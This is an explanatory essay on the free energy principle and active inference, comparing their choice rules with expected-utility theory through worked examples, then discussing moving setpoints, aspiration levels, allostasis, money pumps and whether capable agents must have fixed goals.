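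The argument starts with a system that settles into a stable pattern despite random disturbances, so that each state has a fixed long-run probability. Part of the system is a thing, such as a cell, whose boundary is a Markov blanket, which means that once we know the state of the boundary, the inside gives no further information about the outside. The boundary consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. Friston argued in 2013 that the inside of any such thing will appear to infer what is happening outside, and that its inner and active states will change in ways that reduce free energy.

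Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found gaps in this argument. Different papers had defined the blanket in two ways, by which parts influence which and by which parts are statistically independent, and neither definition implies the other. In one of their counterexamples, which has four variables (the outside, the senses, the actions and the inside), the inside and the outside never act on each other directly but remain correlated even when the senses and actions are known. They also showed that the central lemma, taken at face value, is false even when both definitions hold. Where the lemma does hold, the supposed belief can still be arbitrarily far from the correct one. They left open whether the argument could be repaired, and their critique doesn't affect models that simply assume an agent that minimises free energy.

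Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied that of these observations "some are correct and none confound the FEP". They conceded that early versions had left assumptions unstated, and restricted the principle to systems that satisfy both definitions. They argued that the size of the distance between the actual and correct beliefs doesn't matter as long as it is roughly constant, because raising a whole hillside by the same amount doesn't change which way is down, but they admitted that nothing guarantees a constant distance. They concluded that we can always read such a system as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference".

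The hillside argument explains how the system could move as if it were minimising free energy. But Biehl and colleagues also asked whether the system has the right beliefs, and the distance between its beliefs and the correct ones can be constant and still large. Friston and his co-authors offer a second reading, which stipulates that the inner states, on average, stand for the correct beliefs. The distance is then zero, but only because an observer has assigned the beliefs, much as Virgo and colleagues' observer did for a thermostat.

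Da Costa realised as a student that the principle was a physicist's intuition without rigorous foundations, and he later derived versions of it under explicit conditions in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2023). It is still uncertain how many real systems meet such conditions. Raja and colleagues argued in 2021 that some interesting systems have no Markov blanket. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) replies that a blanket becomes almost certain as systems grow more complex, but it uses a weaker definition that allows some leakage.

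We would learn little about desire even from a perfect derivation. In Da Costa's results, a system looks after a disturbance as if it is returning to its preferred states, but "preferred" means only that the system tends to end up in them. A marble in a shaken bowl has preferred states in this sense, just as it had a purpose under Rosenblueth and Wiener's definition.

On this reading, the principle doesn't give an organism a final objective either. *The Dialectics of Free Energy Minimization* (2019) describes the organism's "goal" as keeping the process itself going, which is close to Hobbes's view of felicity. An engineer who builds an agent to minimise surprise under a fixed model does give it a fixed objective. If the model expects temperatures in a bell curve around 37°C, the agent can rest when it reaches 37°C. If the agent can also change the curve, it can instead get used to the cold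 by learning to expect lower temperatures.

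## The active inference agent choosing between gambles

Active inference agents choose the plan that minimises expected free energy, which is average surprise minus a further term. If they minimised average surprise alone, they would be expected-utility maximisers. The further term leads them to take some gambles that no expected-utility maximiser would take.

### One score in two forms

The agent has a model that predicts, for each plan, which hidden states of the world will come about and what it will observe. It also has a preferred distribution, the probabilities with which it expects, and so seeks, each observation. Van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, define the score of a plan in two ways and prove them equal:

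expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

expected free energy = −(information gain) − (expected log preference)

Risk is the KL divergence of the predicted distribution over observations from the preferred one. It equals the sum of q × ln(q/p) over all observations, where q is an observation's predicted probability and p is its preferred probability. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about observations that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state. It equals the entropy of the observations in each state, averaged over the states the plan may lead to. Information gain is how far, on average, the observations will move the agent's beliefs about the hidden state. Expected log preference is the average of ln p over the predicted observations, and its negative is the average surprise under the preferred distribution.

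Suppose a hungry animal thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a bush has berries. It can look in daylight, when it always sees correctly whether berries are there, or at dusk, when it sees correctly 80 per cent of the time. Its preferred distribution assigns a probability of 90 per cent to seeing berries and 10 per cent to seeing none.

| | Daylight | Dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.511 | 0.511 |
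| Ambiguity | 0 | 0.500 |
| **Risk + ambiguity** | **0.511** | **1.011** |
| Average surprise | 1.204 | 1.204 |
| Information gain | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| **Average surprise − information gain** | **0.511** | **1.011** |

The animal expects to see berries half the time in either light, so the risk is the same. It prefers daylight because what it sees at dusk is ambiguous, even if it cannot act on what it learns. An expected-utility maximiser that used the log preferences as utilities would be indifferent unless it could act on what it saw. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) connects the avoidance of ambiguity with the drunkard's search, in which someone who has lost his keys at night looks first under the streetlight.

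The two forms agree because risk equals average surprise minus the entropy of the predicted observations. Part of that entropy is ambiguity, and the rest is information gain, the amount the agent expects to learn about the hidden state from the observations. Adding ambiguity to risk therefore gives average surprise minus information gain. This equality is exact when the agent has preferences over observations. Some versions measure risk over hidden states instead, and Da Costa and colleagues show that average surprise minus information gain is then only a lower bound on risk plus ambiguity.

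### A coin worth more than either prize

Now let the agent observe every outcome fully. Ambiguity is then zero, and the score is the risk alone. There are two outcomes, A and B, and the preferred distribution gives half to each. The agent can have A for certain, B for certain, or a fair coin toss between them:

A for certain: 1 × ln(1/0.5) = 0.693

B for certain: 1 × ln(1/0.5) = 0.693

Fair coin: 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.5) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.5) = 0

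Lower scores are better, so the agent strictly prefers the coin to either of its prizes. An expected-utility maximiser can't do this, because it values the coin at the average of A's and B's utilities, and an average can't be higher than both.

The agent breaks the independence axiom. It is indifferent between A and B, so the axiom requires it to remain indifferent when each is mixed half and half with A. The first mixture is A itself and the second is the fair coin, but the agent prefers the coin.

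The other three axioms hold as long as every outcome has a preferred probability above zero. Each gamble gets a single number, so the preferences are complete and transitive. That number changes smoothly with the odds, so the preferences are also continuous. If an outcome has a preferred probability of zero, any chance of it makes the risk infinite. The agent then refuses every gamble that includes that outcome, which violates continuity in the same way as the agent that gives breathing strict priority over food.

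The agent chooses the coin because it tries to match a distribution, whereas an expected-utility maximiser would look for the most likely good outcome. The effect is stranger when one prize is better than the other. If the preferred distribution gives A 80 per cent and B 20 per cent, A for certain scores 0.223 and B for certain scores 1.609. Lower scores are better, so the agent prefers A to B. Yet its favourite option is a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of A and a 20 per cent chance of B, which scores 0. It is also indifferent between A for certain and a fair coin.

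This differs from the taste for variety that makes people eat fish on some evenings and meat on others, because the agent gets no credit for variety it can foresee. Suppose the preferred distribution gives fish and meat a probability of one half each on two successive evenings, independently. Each of the four possible sequences then has a preferred probability of a quarter. Planning fish and then meat in advance scores 1.386, the same as planning fish for both evenings. Only tossing a coin each evening scores 0.

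Even an agent whose preferred distribution looks just like a drive with a single setpoint does not simply minimise deviations. Suppose its preferred distribution for body temperature is a bell curve around 37°C with a standard deviation of 0.5°C. One plan would keep the temperature around 37°C with a standard deviation of about 0.1°C, and another would let it vary with a standard deviation of 0.5°C. The first plan has smaller deviations and less average surprise, but its risk is 1.13 and the second plan's is 0, so the agent chooses the second.

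In van Oostrum and colleagues' version, the agent picks each plan with probability proportional to e^(−score), so it doesn't always take the plan with the lowest score. Offered A, B and the coin, it would choose the coin half the time and each certain prize a quarter of the time.

### Is expected utility a special case?

Da Costa and colleagues write that active inference "englobes the principles of expected utility theory". *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) describes how active inference reduces to expected utility theory when sources of uncertainty are removed one at a time. If the agent can observe the state directly, ambiguity disappears and only risk is left, an objective that engineers call KL control. Removing information gain as well leaves the expected log preference, which is equivalent to expected utility.

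The first step makes an assumption about the world that holds in some situations. The second step deletes the information gain term from the formula. In a fully observed world, information gain equals the entropy of the outcome, because seeing the outcome removes all the agent's uncertainty about it. The coin's advantage of 0.693 is the information the agent will get by seeing how the coin lands. Unless it is deleted, the term is zero only when each action has a certain result, and a ranking like Mises's is already enough for choosing between certain results.

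There is a better argument for the special case. Suppose a designer sets each outcome's preferred probability in proportion to e^(βu), where u is a utility and β a positive number. After dividing by β and dropping a constant, the agent minimises

−(expected utility) − (entropy of the outcome)/β

With three outcomes, the entropy is at most ln 3, or about 1.10. If β is 100, the last term is at most 0.011 units of utility, so the agent behaves like an expected-utility maximiser except when options are nearly tied. Expected-utility maximisation is therefore the limit of active inference as β grows. In the coin example the prizes are exactly tied, so the agent prefers the coin at every finite β.

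### The rat and the cue

In *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, Kuhn (2025) uses "subsumption thesis" for the claim that active inference contains expected utility, and tests the claim on its supporters' examples. Most of these involve a T-shaped maze. A rat starts in the middle. One upper arm holds a reward worth 1 and the other a punishment worth −1, with both arrangements equally likely. A cue at the bottom shows which arm holds the reward. The rat has two moves and can't leave an upper arm once it has entered.

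Noor Sajid and colleagues had argued that an expected-utility agent performs badly here because it places no value on information and so is indifferent to visiting the cue. Kuhn replies by writing down the two lotteries. Going straight to an arm is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, while visiting the cue and then going to the reward is worth 1, so an expected-utility agent visits the cue even without a bonus for curiosity.

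Friston and colleagues similarly wrote that the same game, which they described as a three-armed bandit, confounds agents who follow Bayesian decision theory, because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff. That is true of fixed sequences such as "cue, then left", but not of the plan "cue, then whichever arm it points to". Expected-utility theory has always allowed such plans, which depend on what the agent learns. In Friston and colleagues' simulation the cue was right 95 per cent of the time, so following it is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9.

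Friston and colleagues' own paper introduces an active inference agent that plans this way. For each possible observation, it works out what it would then believe and do. The "unsophisticated" agent goes to the cue only because it will learn something there, whereas this one also foresees how it will use the knowledge. They note that in the limit where the agent always takes the best action, their method becomes a form of Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning, which plans over the agent's future beliefs and works with any reward. The ability to seek useful information therefore comes from the planning, and an expected-utility maximiser can have it too.

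Da Costa and colleagues use a harder version of the maze, in which the rat can leave an arm after a mistake. Each step in the right arm earns $1,000 and each step in the wrong one loses $1,000. A rat that visits the cue first is certain to end with $1,000. If it goes straight to an arm, it has an equal chance of ending with $2,000 or nothing, because it can correct a mistake on the second move. Both strategies average $1,000, and Da Costa and colleagues want an agent that takes the certain $1,000, as most people do. They report that the active inference agent goes to the cue, while the reward-maximising agent chooses its first move at random and stays in the middle a quarter of the time.

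That comparison is unfair to the second agent, because it considers only the immediate rewards of the first move. An agent that added up the rewards from both steps would never stay in the middle, because staying would give it an expected total of zero. It would still be indifferent between the cue and an arm only if its utility were proportional to money, but Kuhn gives it a utility equal to the reward raised to a power c. If c is 0.5 and rewards are in thousands of dollars, the gamble is worth 0.5 × √2 = 0.71 and the certain reward is worth 1, so the agent goes to the cue.

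Da Costa and colleagues concede much of this. They show that a reward agent will copy the active inference agent if we charge it $1 for staying in the middle and count the punishment as −1,001. They object that we have no basis for choosing −1,001 over −1,005, and that in complicated environments the choice could matter a good deal. But someone also has to choose the preferred distribution. They set the log preferences for the reward and the punishment 1,000 above and 1,000 below neutral. With those numbers an arm has the same expected log preference as the cue. It also has the same entropy, as the rat is equally unsure which arm holds the reward, and the same ambiguity of zero, because each state produces one certain observation. The formula therefore scores the two equally, so the caution has to come from some asymmetry in the preferences.

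Van Oostrum and colleagues' maze has such an asymmetry. They set the preferred probabilities of a reward, no reward and a loss in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. Compared with no reward, a reward raises the log preference by 0.405 and a loss lowers it by 0.693. An expected-utility maximiser with these log preferences as its utilities would be just as cautious.

### The paraglider

Kuhn's own example has no hidden states. A paraglider can climb one of two mountains separated by a chasm. The first is 1 kilometre high, and she has a 0.6 chance of reaching the top and a 0.4 chance of falling into the chasm, which counts as a height of 0. The second is 1.5 kilometres high, with a 0.4 chance of the top and a 0.6 chance of the chasm. Kuhn sets each outcome's preferred probability in proportion to e^(height). Both climbs have an expected height of 0.6 and an entropy of 0.673, so both score −1.273 after we drop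 a constant, and the active inference agent is indifferent. An expected-utility agent can prefer either mountain, depending on its utility function. If its utility is the square root of height, it prefers the first mountain, with an expected utility of 0.6 against 0.49. If its utility is the square of height, it prefers the second, with 0.9 against 0.6.

This shows that expected utility can express an attitude to risk that active inference lacks when its preferences follow height directly. But if we put the square root of height into the preferred distribution, the active inference agent also chooses the safer mountain. Kuhn anticipates this, and doubts that a theory derived from physics can allow each agent its own utility function. This doubt seems too strong, because a camel and a penguin already have different preferred temperatures.

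The example also hides the main difference between the theories, since the two climbs have the same entropy. If we add a gentle hill 1.2 kilometres high, with a path that can't fail, its score is −1.2, which is worse than the first mountain's −1.273. The active inference agent will therefore take a 40 per cent chance of falling into the chasm in order to fly from 1 kilometre, even though the hill guarantees a flight from 1.2 kilometres, which is better than the mountain's best outcome.

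The absurdity goes away if we measure height in metres. The hill then scores −1,200 and the first mountain about −601, so the agent takes the hill. Changing units doesn't affect an expected-utility maximiser's choices, but in active inference the unit determines how much utility the agent will give up for a given amount of entropy. A designer who overlooks this may build an agent that gives up utility for randomness.

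### Kuhn's bridge through bounded rationality

Kuhn also shows how to turn one kind of agent into the other. He starts with an expected-utility agent that can't deliberate for ever. It has a prior distribution over results and can only move a limited distance from it, measured by KL divergence. This turns its objective into

expected utility − (1/β) × KL divergence from the prior

where a small β means that deliberation is costly. The best distribution under this objective is in proportion to the prior multiplied by e^(βu). Kuhn then uses that distribution as a target, assumes that it doesn't depend on the action, and has the agent choose the action whose predicted results diverge from it least. In a fully observed problem, this is exactly what the active inference agent does.

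When some states are hidden, the boundedly rational agent's score is the expected free energy without the ambiguity term, which leaves only the risk. In the berry example, this score is 0.511 both in daylight and at dusk, so the agent has no reason to prefer looking in daylight.

The bridge depends on where we put the penalty for deliberation. In Gottwald and Braun's version, the penalty applies to the agent's choice of action, and the world's own randomness neither adds to an action's value nor subtracts from it. Each action's value is its ordinary expected utility, and the agent chooses better actions more often but not always. If A and B are equally good and the agent has no prior leaning, it would pick A, B and the coin a third of the time each. This agent makes random mistakes, but it has no preference for gambling. Kuhn's agent acquires that preference when the solution to one problem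 becomes the target of the next.

### A designed objective

Gottwald and Braun compare two ways to build preferences into active inference. In the more common one, the agent computes the expected free energy of each action and uses it to set the action's probability. In the other, which they call direct active inference, the designer multiplies the model's probability of each future observation by that observation's preferred probability and lets ordinary inference find the action. They conclude that the choice between these methods "does not follow from first principles" and describe expected free energy as handcrafted.

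Gottwald and Braun also find that the first method doesn't minimise a single free energy. The score depends on the agent's beliefs about the future, which the agent is still adjusting, so the target changes during the calculation. In practice, researchers optimise beliefs and actions separately. Gottwald and Braun regard this as a design decision that the mathematics of free energy doesn't require. They also show that a common simplification, which treats successive hidden states as independent, can stop the agent from reaching a goal in simple grid worlds.

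The two methods give different results for the coin. In direct active inference with exact calculations, an action's weight is the preferred probability averaged over the action's possible outcomes. When the preferred distribution is 50 to 50, the weight is 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 for the coin, so the agent is indifferent. When it is 80 to 20, A for certain has a weight of 0.8 and a gamble that gives A with probability 0.8 and B otherwise has a weight of 0.68, so the agent favours the certain A. This average is an expected utility, with the preferred probability as the utility.

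*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2026, first posted in November 2025) tries to rebuild active inference without the free energy principle. Kenny's agent minimises a single KL divergence for both perception and action. For past observations, this divergence equals the usual free energy. For the future, the agent compares the states it predicts under each plan with the states it prefers, and chooses the plan with the smallest divergence.

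Kenny also examines how researchers derive the standard formula, and finds two approximations. One treats the agent's beliefs about future states as if future observations wouldn't change them. The other replaces the model's joint probability of states and observations with the agent's approximate beliefs about the states multiplied by the probability of the observations. Taken together, they make states and observations independent, so the information gain would have to be zero. That is awkward, because information gain is the term for which people value the formula. Without the approximations, Kenny gets

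expected free energy = KL divergence over states + entropy of the observations

Kenny regards the entropy term as a possible safeguard against overconfident predictions, and leaves its usefulness to be tested by experiment. In a fully observed world, the term also determines whether the agent satisfies the independence axiom. The KL divergence is average surprise minus entropy, so adding the entropy back leaves only average surprise, which is the negative of an expected utility. An agent that minimised the expected free energy Kenny derives would therefore satisfy the axiom, whereas the agent that minimises his divergence still prefers the coin.

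He also mentions a way to plan that takes less computation. It measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from the preferred distribution to the predicted one, so any plan that rules out a preferred outcome has an infinite score.

| Objective | A for certain | B for certain | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard expected free energy (lower is better) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Kenny's divergence (lower is better) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
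| Kenny's expected free energy, without the approximations (lower is better) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Divergence in the opposite direction (lower is better) | infinite | infinite | 0 |
| Direct active inference (higher is better) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Whether an active inference agent maximises expected utility depends on which formula its designer chose. Supporters' strongest argument for the standard formula was that it follows from physics, but that can't settle the choice while the derivations differ in how they treat an entropy term.

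### Putting beliefs into the outcomes

A defender of expected utility could reply that we have described the outcomes too coarsely, as we did with the drunkard before we accounted for his thirst. The agent cares about what it believes as well as what it gets, so the outcomes should include its beliefs.

This works for information about things the agent can't change. The animal can't affect whether the bush has berries, so its information gain is its fixed present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty it will have after looking. We can define the utility of an outcome as the log preference for what the animal sees, minus the entropy of what it then believes. Looking in daylight is worth −1.204 and looking at dusk −1.704, the same gap of 0.5 as before. The animal has an ordinary preference for being sure of things. We could write down this utility before seeing what the animal does, and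 its choices satisfy independence.

Once the coin has landed on A, however, the agent has A and knows it, just as it would if A had been certain from the start. The scores differ even though the prize and the final belief are the same. The reply therefore works only if we include how probable A was beforehand, so that "A when A was certain" and "A when A had an even chance" count as different outcomes. If p is the preferred probability and q the earlier prediction, we can give each outcome a utility of ln p − ln q. The first is then worth −0.693 and the second 0, and averaging these utilities reproduces the agent's choices.

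But "A when A had an even chance" can occur only in a gamble that gives A an even chance. We can't offer it for certain or mix it in new proportions with something else, so the independence axiom no longer rules anything out. The same method could represent any agent that gives each gamble a score, whatever the scores are. The triviality objection therefore applies to gambles as it did to histories.

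Sometimes a gamble is part of the outcome. A parent with one sweet and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the sweet to either child outright, because a child who loses a fair toss has less to complain about. We can test this explanation by looking at what happens after the coin lands. The parent won't toss again, but the active inference agent will want to. If the coin lands on A, the agent scores its future again, gives A for certain a score of 0.693, and prefers another toss. If it looked only one toss ahead and the fee for each toss were small enough, it would keep paying. Including the gamble in the outcome therefore explains the agent's first choice but not its second, because an agent that valued "A when A had an even chance" would already have what it wanted.

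### A target that no outcome can meet

The standard agent compares the predicted results of its plans, so it looks ahead in a way that Hull's rat and the thermostat don't. Its goal is satiable because a score of 0 can't be improved, but when there are several preferred outcomes, only a forecast can reach that score. Only one outcome then happens, and the agent is dissatisfied again as soon as it knows which one.

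Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes the preferred distribution as a model of homeostatic setpoints that can work like an explicit reward. In many simulations, the designer specifies this distribution separately from the agent's model of the world, which gives the agent a fixed final objective. Kiefer argues that this separation isn't fundamental to active inference. In some versions, the agent's preferences are what its own model predicts, averaged over its possible actions.

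## The agent whose setpoint moves

Most of the agents so far have had a target that nature or a designer fixed in advance, but Hobbes's restless man turns to a new desire as soon as he attains the last one. Suppose a lord owns ten square miles of land and wants twelve. He gains one a year, so he reaches twelve after two years, and his setpoint then rises to fourteen. If this pattern continues, after fifty years he owns sixty and wants sixty-two. His deviation is never more than two, but it returns each time he reaches his setpoint, so he keeps taking land until none is left.

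The lord's estate grows without limit, but he never prefers exceeding his present setpoint to just meeting it. The king could tell him from a land maximiser by offering him, at the start, either two more square miles or ninety. A maximiser would take the ninety. If the lord minimises his deviation from his present setpoint, he takes the two, because the ninety would bring his estate to a hundred square miles, 88 more than he wants. If only a shortfall bothers him, he doesn't care which he gets, because either offer removes it.

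Whether the lord is heading for some final state depends on how his setpoint moves. If each rise were half the one before, his targets would be 12, 13, 13.5, 13.75 square miles and so on, and would never pass 14. He would be heading for 14 square miles without ever having aimed at it, and a neighbour who kept records might work out that figure before he did.

### Aspiration levels

Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) gave an early account of why targets move. Simon saw no evidence that people facing complicated choices do the calculations that expected-utility theory requires. He suggested that they sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, with the boundary at an aspiration level. A man selling his house might set the boundary at $15,000 and then treat offers of $16,000 and $25,000 alike. This can save a lot of work. Simon estimated that the next sixteen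 moves from the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ lines of play. By looking for a good move instead of the best one, he needed to examine fewer than a hundred.

The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Simon called this principle vague, but it is useful because it means a seller who asks too much will lower his price until an offer satisfies him. Unlike Hobbes's lord, this kind of agent can respond to failure by lowering its aspiration level. It can also search more widely, and Simon counted an agent as more persistent the more it relied on searching instead.

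An agent's target can change while its aim stays the same, as Simon showed in an appendix about the house. The seller's lowest acceptable price on any day should equal what he can expect to get if he doesn't sell that day. Suppose he receives one offer a day, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and must sell by the third day. On the last day he must accept any offer, and the average is $15,000, so on the second day he should refuse anything lower. If he follows this rule, he can expect ($18,000 + $15,000 + $15,000)/3, or $16,000, from waiting until the second day, so $16,000 is his lowest acceptable price on the first. His target falls each day, but he is maximising the expected sale price throughout.

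Most sellers don't know these probabilities. Simon's ordinary seller starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts it until he gets an offer he accepts. He might be learning about the market, or he might be getting used to good offers. In either case he will refuse $15,000 after a run of high offers and accept it after a run of low ones. We could tell which by showing him reliable figures for what similar houses fetch. If he has only been learning, he will base his price on them, but if his wants have changed, he may hold out for more even though he believes the figures.

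### Targets that move ahead of demand

The body also changes its targets, often before anything has gone wrong. *Stratodynamics* (2026) gives several examples: the hormone cortisol rises before we wake, blood pressure rises before exertion, and the sight or smell of food can trigger insulin release before any of the meal's glucose reaches the blood. Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced the term "allostasis" for this kind of regulation in 1988.

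Sterling (2004), in *Principles of Allostasis*, contrasts allostasis with homeostasis, which he describes as clamping each variable at a setpoint by sensing and correcting errors. His later paper *Allostasis* (2012) argues that the body's goal is survival and reproduction, not constancy. On this view, the body continually adjusts its internal state to serve that goal, and anticipates needs because waiting for errors is inefficient. Conant and Ashby also criticized thermostats for responding only after an error occurs.

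Sterling wants allostasis to replace homeostasis, but *A Copernican Approach to Brain Advancement* reports doubts that allostasis adds anything. Critics point out that Claude Bernard and Walter Cannon, the physiologists most associated with homeostasis, knew that bodily variables change. Few people dispute that the brain anticipates needs, and many researchers now distinguish reactive from predictive homeostasis.

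Anticipation alone doesn't show that a setpoint has moved. Yoshida and colleagues say that a homeostatic learner could have a setpoint that something else controls, but they note that a learner with a fixed setpoint can look allostatic because it plans ahead. The rats that warmed themselves before an expected dose of alcohol may have been defending the same temperature.

Powers's test for a controlled variable can separate the two cases. We disturb the variable while it is away from its usual value and see what value the body returns it to. Someone with a rising fever may shiver and reach for a blanket at 38°C, which makes sense only if the body is now defending a higher temperature. If a rat were warming itself only to offset the alcohol, it should welcome an outside heater that warmed it instead.

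Even when a setpoint really moves, the change may serve another target that stays fixed. If blood pressure rises before a run so that the muscles get enough oxygen, the target for pressure changes but the target for oxygen doesn't, much as a higher loop resets a lower one in Powers's theory. Sterling also holds that all the changes serve a constant end, survival and reproduction, though the body, like Hull's rat, needn't represent that end.

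### Getting used to good fortune

Adaptation is a third way for a target to move. Suppose a man's pay rises from £30,000 to £40,000, and his pleasure depends on the gap between his pay and the pay he is used to. If the pay he is used to moves halfway towards his actual pay each year, the rise feels like a gain of £10,000 at first, £5,000 after one year and £2,500 after two. After four years, he barely notices it. The pain of a pay cut fades in the same way.

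Unlike the lord's setpoint, the man's moves towards his present state and stops when it gets there. If he only wants to remove a deviation, he can wait for it to disappear. But he becomes restless if he wants to stay above his setpoint. To keep feeling £5,000 better off than he is used to, he needs a rise of £2,500 every year.

In *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2023) treats it as common knowledge that people adapt like this to both good and bad fortune, and he groups the process with the daily rise and fall of hunger. He mentions severe depression as an exception, in which the return to normal seems to fail. He argues that such loops are an "existence proof" that values can change safely in intelligent creatures.

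He points out that fairly simple circuits in the hypothalamus, deep in the brain, change how much an animal wants food several times a day. The animal keeps its skills without relearning them and hardly ever resists the change. Insects have such circuits too, without a cortex, so the method must be old and probably simple. He concludes that there must be learning algorithms that let something outside the learner change its goals while it runs. If engineers could find one, they could correct an AI system's goals without retraining it.

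Millidge suggests a mechanism in which the learner stores a separate value for each need. Suppose the left path is worth 8 for food and 1 for water, and the right path 2 for food and 6 for water. A hungry animal that gives food a weight of 1 and water 0.2 scores the left path at 8.2 and the right at 3.2. When it is thirsty and the weights are reversed, the scores are 2.6 and 6.4, so it immediately turns right. These sums are exact only if the stored values all assume the same future behaviour, but a thirsty animal will also behave differently after the turn. Millidge thinks a mechanism like this could even explain the rats that rushed to the salt lever, whereas Dayan and Berridge inferred that the rats had predicted the salt.

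The argument shows that a creature's present wants can change smoothly, but it is less clear that anything deeper changes. Millidge notes that a utility function could cover the state of the loop, as the homeostatic learner's does. In that case the animal's preferences never change, and it has nothing to resist when a meal ends. A better test would be a change that the creature can foresee and that works against what it now wants. People sometimes resist such changes, and Millidge suspects that many would remove their own loops if they could, to enjoy pleasures without building up a tolerance.

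### Two ways to build it

The designer of an agent with a moving setpoint has to decide whether the agent should plan for the movement. In one design, the agent treats the setpoint as part of the state of the world, alongside land or temperature, and minimises the deviation it predicts over its whole future. This agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, with a fixed utility function over a state that includes the setpoint.

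Foresight would change the lord's behaviour a good deal. Suppose he adds up his squared deviations at the start of each of the next ten years. If he carries on as before, his deviations alternate between two and one, and the total is 25. If he stops at eleven square miles, he never succeeds, so his setpoint never rises, and the total is 13. He does better still if he can freeze the setpoint at twelve or lower it to the ten he already owns.

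| Plan | Total, measured from each year's own setpoint | Total, measured from today's setpoint of twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on conquering | 25 | 145 |
| Stop at eleven | 13 | 13 |
| Freeze the setpoint at twelve | 5 | 5 |
| Lower the setpoint to ten | 0 | 40 |

The two columns correspond to different utility functions. In the first, the lord wants to be satisfied with whatever he has, so he lowers his setpoint and never leaves home. In the second, he wants twelve square miles. Lowering the setpoint would be a mistake, because his later self would be content with ten, so his best option is to make sure he always wants twelve. Either way, an agent that looks ahead and can change its own setpoint has a reason to lower it or fix it in place, and a designer who wanted a restless agent gets one that stops being restless.

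The other design always acts on its current setpoint. It doesn't add up its deviations over time, so it has no reason to interfere with its setpoint for the sake of later satisfaction, and it has no single objective that all its actions serve.

### Paying to go round in a circle

The standard objection to such an agent is that others can exploit it. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face.

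Suppose a tenant wants their room at 20°C by day and 24°C by night, and the landlord charges £1 for each change. The tenant pays to turn the heating down every morning and up every evening. At the end of each daily cycle, the room is back at its starting temperature and the tenant has £2 less, which adds up to £730 a year.

But the same is true of a person who buys dinner every evening. By the next evening she is hungry again and has less money. Nobody thinks she is irrational, because she got a dinner for her money, just as the tenant got a cool day and a warm night.

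Whether the tenant has a problem depends on what it wants at noon for the coming night. A sensible tenant already wants the night to be 24°C, just as the diner knows at breakfast that she will want to eat in the evening. Its preferences depend on when it will experience the temperature, but not on when it makes the choice. We could write them down in advance as a utility function over whole days, and by that standard the £2 is well spent if the tenant cares enough about comfort.

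A tenant might instead apply its present setpoint to every hour, so that at noon it wants every hour to be 20°C and at midnight it wants every hour to be 24°C. If it holds a ticket for 24°C on Friday night, it will pay £1 at noon on Thursday to exchange this for a 20°C ticket, then £1 at midnight to change back. It then has its original ticket and £2 less, and has received no heating in return.

A tenant that cares only about the present hour wouldn't buy tickets for Friday, but the landlord can still exploit it. At noon the tenant will sell that night's heating for a penny, and at night it will buy it back for £1.

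A comment on *a confusion about preference orderings*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, makes the same distinction with shirts. Someone who likes green shirts at weekends and red ones on weekdays may pay a dollar every Saturday and every Monday to swap, and each time he gets the shirt he wants. He has a problem if, for the same Monday, he prefers yellow to red, green to yellow and red to green.

### Seeing the trade coming

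An agent that can plan may refuse the trades in a money pump. nostalgebraist objects that money-pump arguments implicitly assume an agent that takes every attractive step without looking at where the steps lead. Another commenter imagines a diner with circular preferences over three pizzas, whose waiter offers to switch her order for a dollar a fixed number of times. If she plans ahead, she refuses every offer but the last and loses one dollar. If the waiter instead rolls a die before each offer and stops unless he rolls a six, she can't tell which offer is the last, so she accepts them all, but she loses only twenty cents on average.

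Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, calls this the foresight response and modifies the pump to get round it. Foresight does stop the tenant with the Friday ticket from making the original trade, because at noon it can see that it will buy the 24°C ticket back at midnight and so waste the first £1. But it might then pay £3 at noon for a lock that holds Friday night at 20°C, and £3 at midnight for a locksmith to open it. The tenant would then be losing money by working against itself instead of by trading tickets with the landlord. If nobody can open the lock, whichever self buys one first decides Friday night's temperature, and the setpoint has in effect stopped moving for that night.

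*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* accepts that a consumer whose tastes change is in general open to a money pump, but identifies a condition, effective consistency, under which nobody trading with her in a market can lead her to impoverish herself.

A defender of the tenant could also say that it values holding a 20°C ticket at noon and a 24°C ticket at midnight, so it got what it paid for. *consistencies as meta preferences* points out that we can always turn inconsistent preferences into consistent ones that depend on time. nostalgebraist raises the triviality objection to such moves, and the remedy is the same as before. If the tenant would happily hold either ticket when nobody was offering to trade, we have no independent reason to think it values holding each ticket at a particular hour.

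### Must a capable agent have fixed goals?

These arguments matter for AI because writers on advanced systems often assume that a capable agent will have a fixed final goal and use all its skills to serve it. In 2022, AI researchers and other writers debated online whether this assumption was justified. Sceptics pointed out that humans became far more capable than other apes without seeming to have such a goal. Some people stop eating meat because they come to care about animals. A believer who loses her faith can no longer aim to serve God. Some people have children partly because they expect parenthood to change what they value, and they welcome the change.

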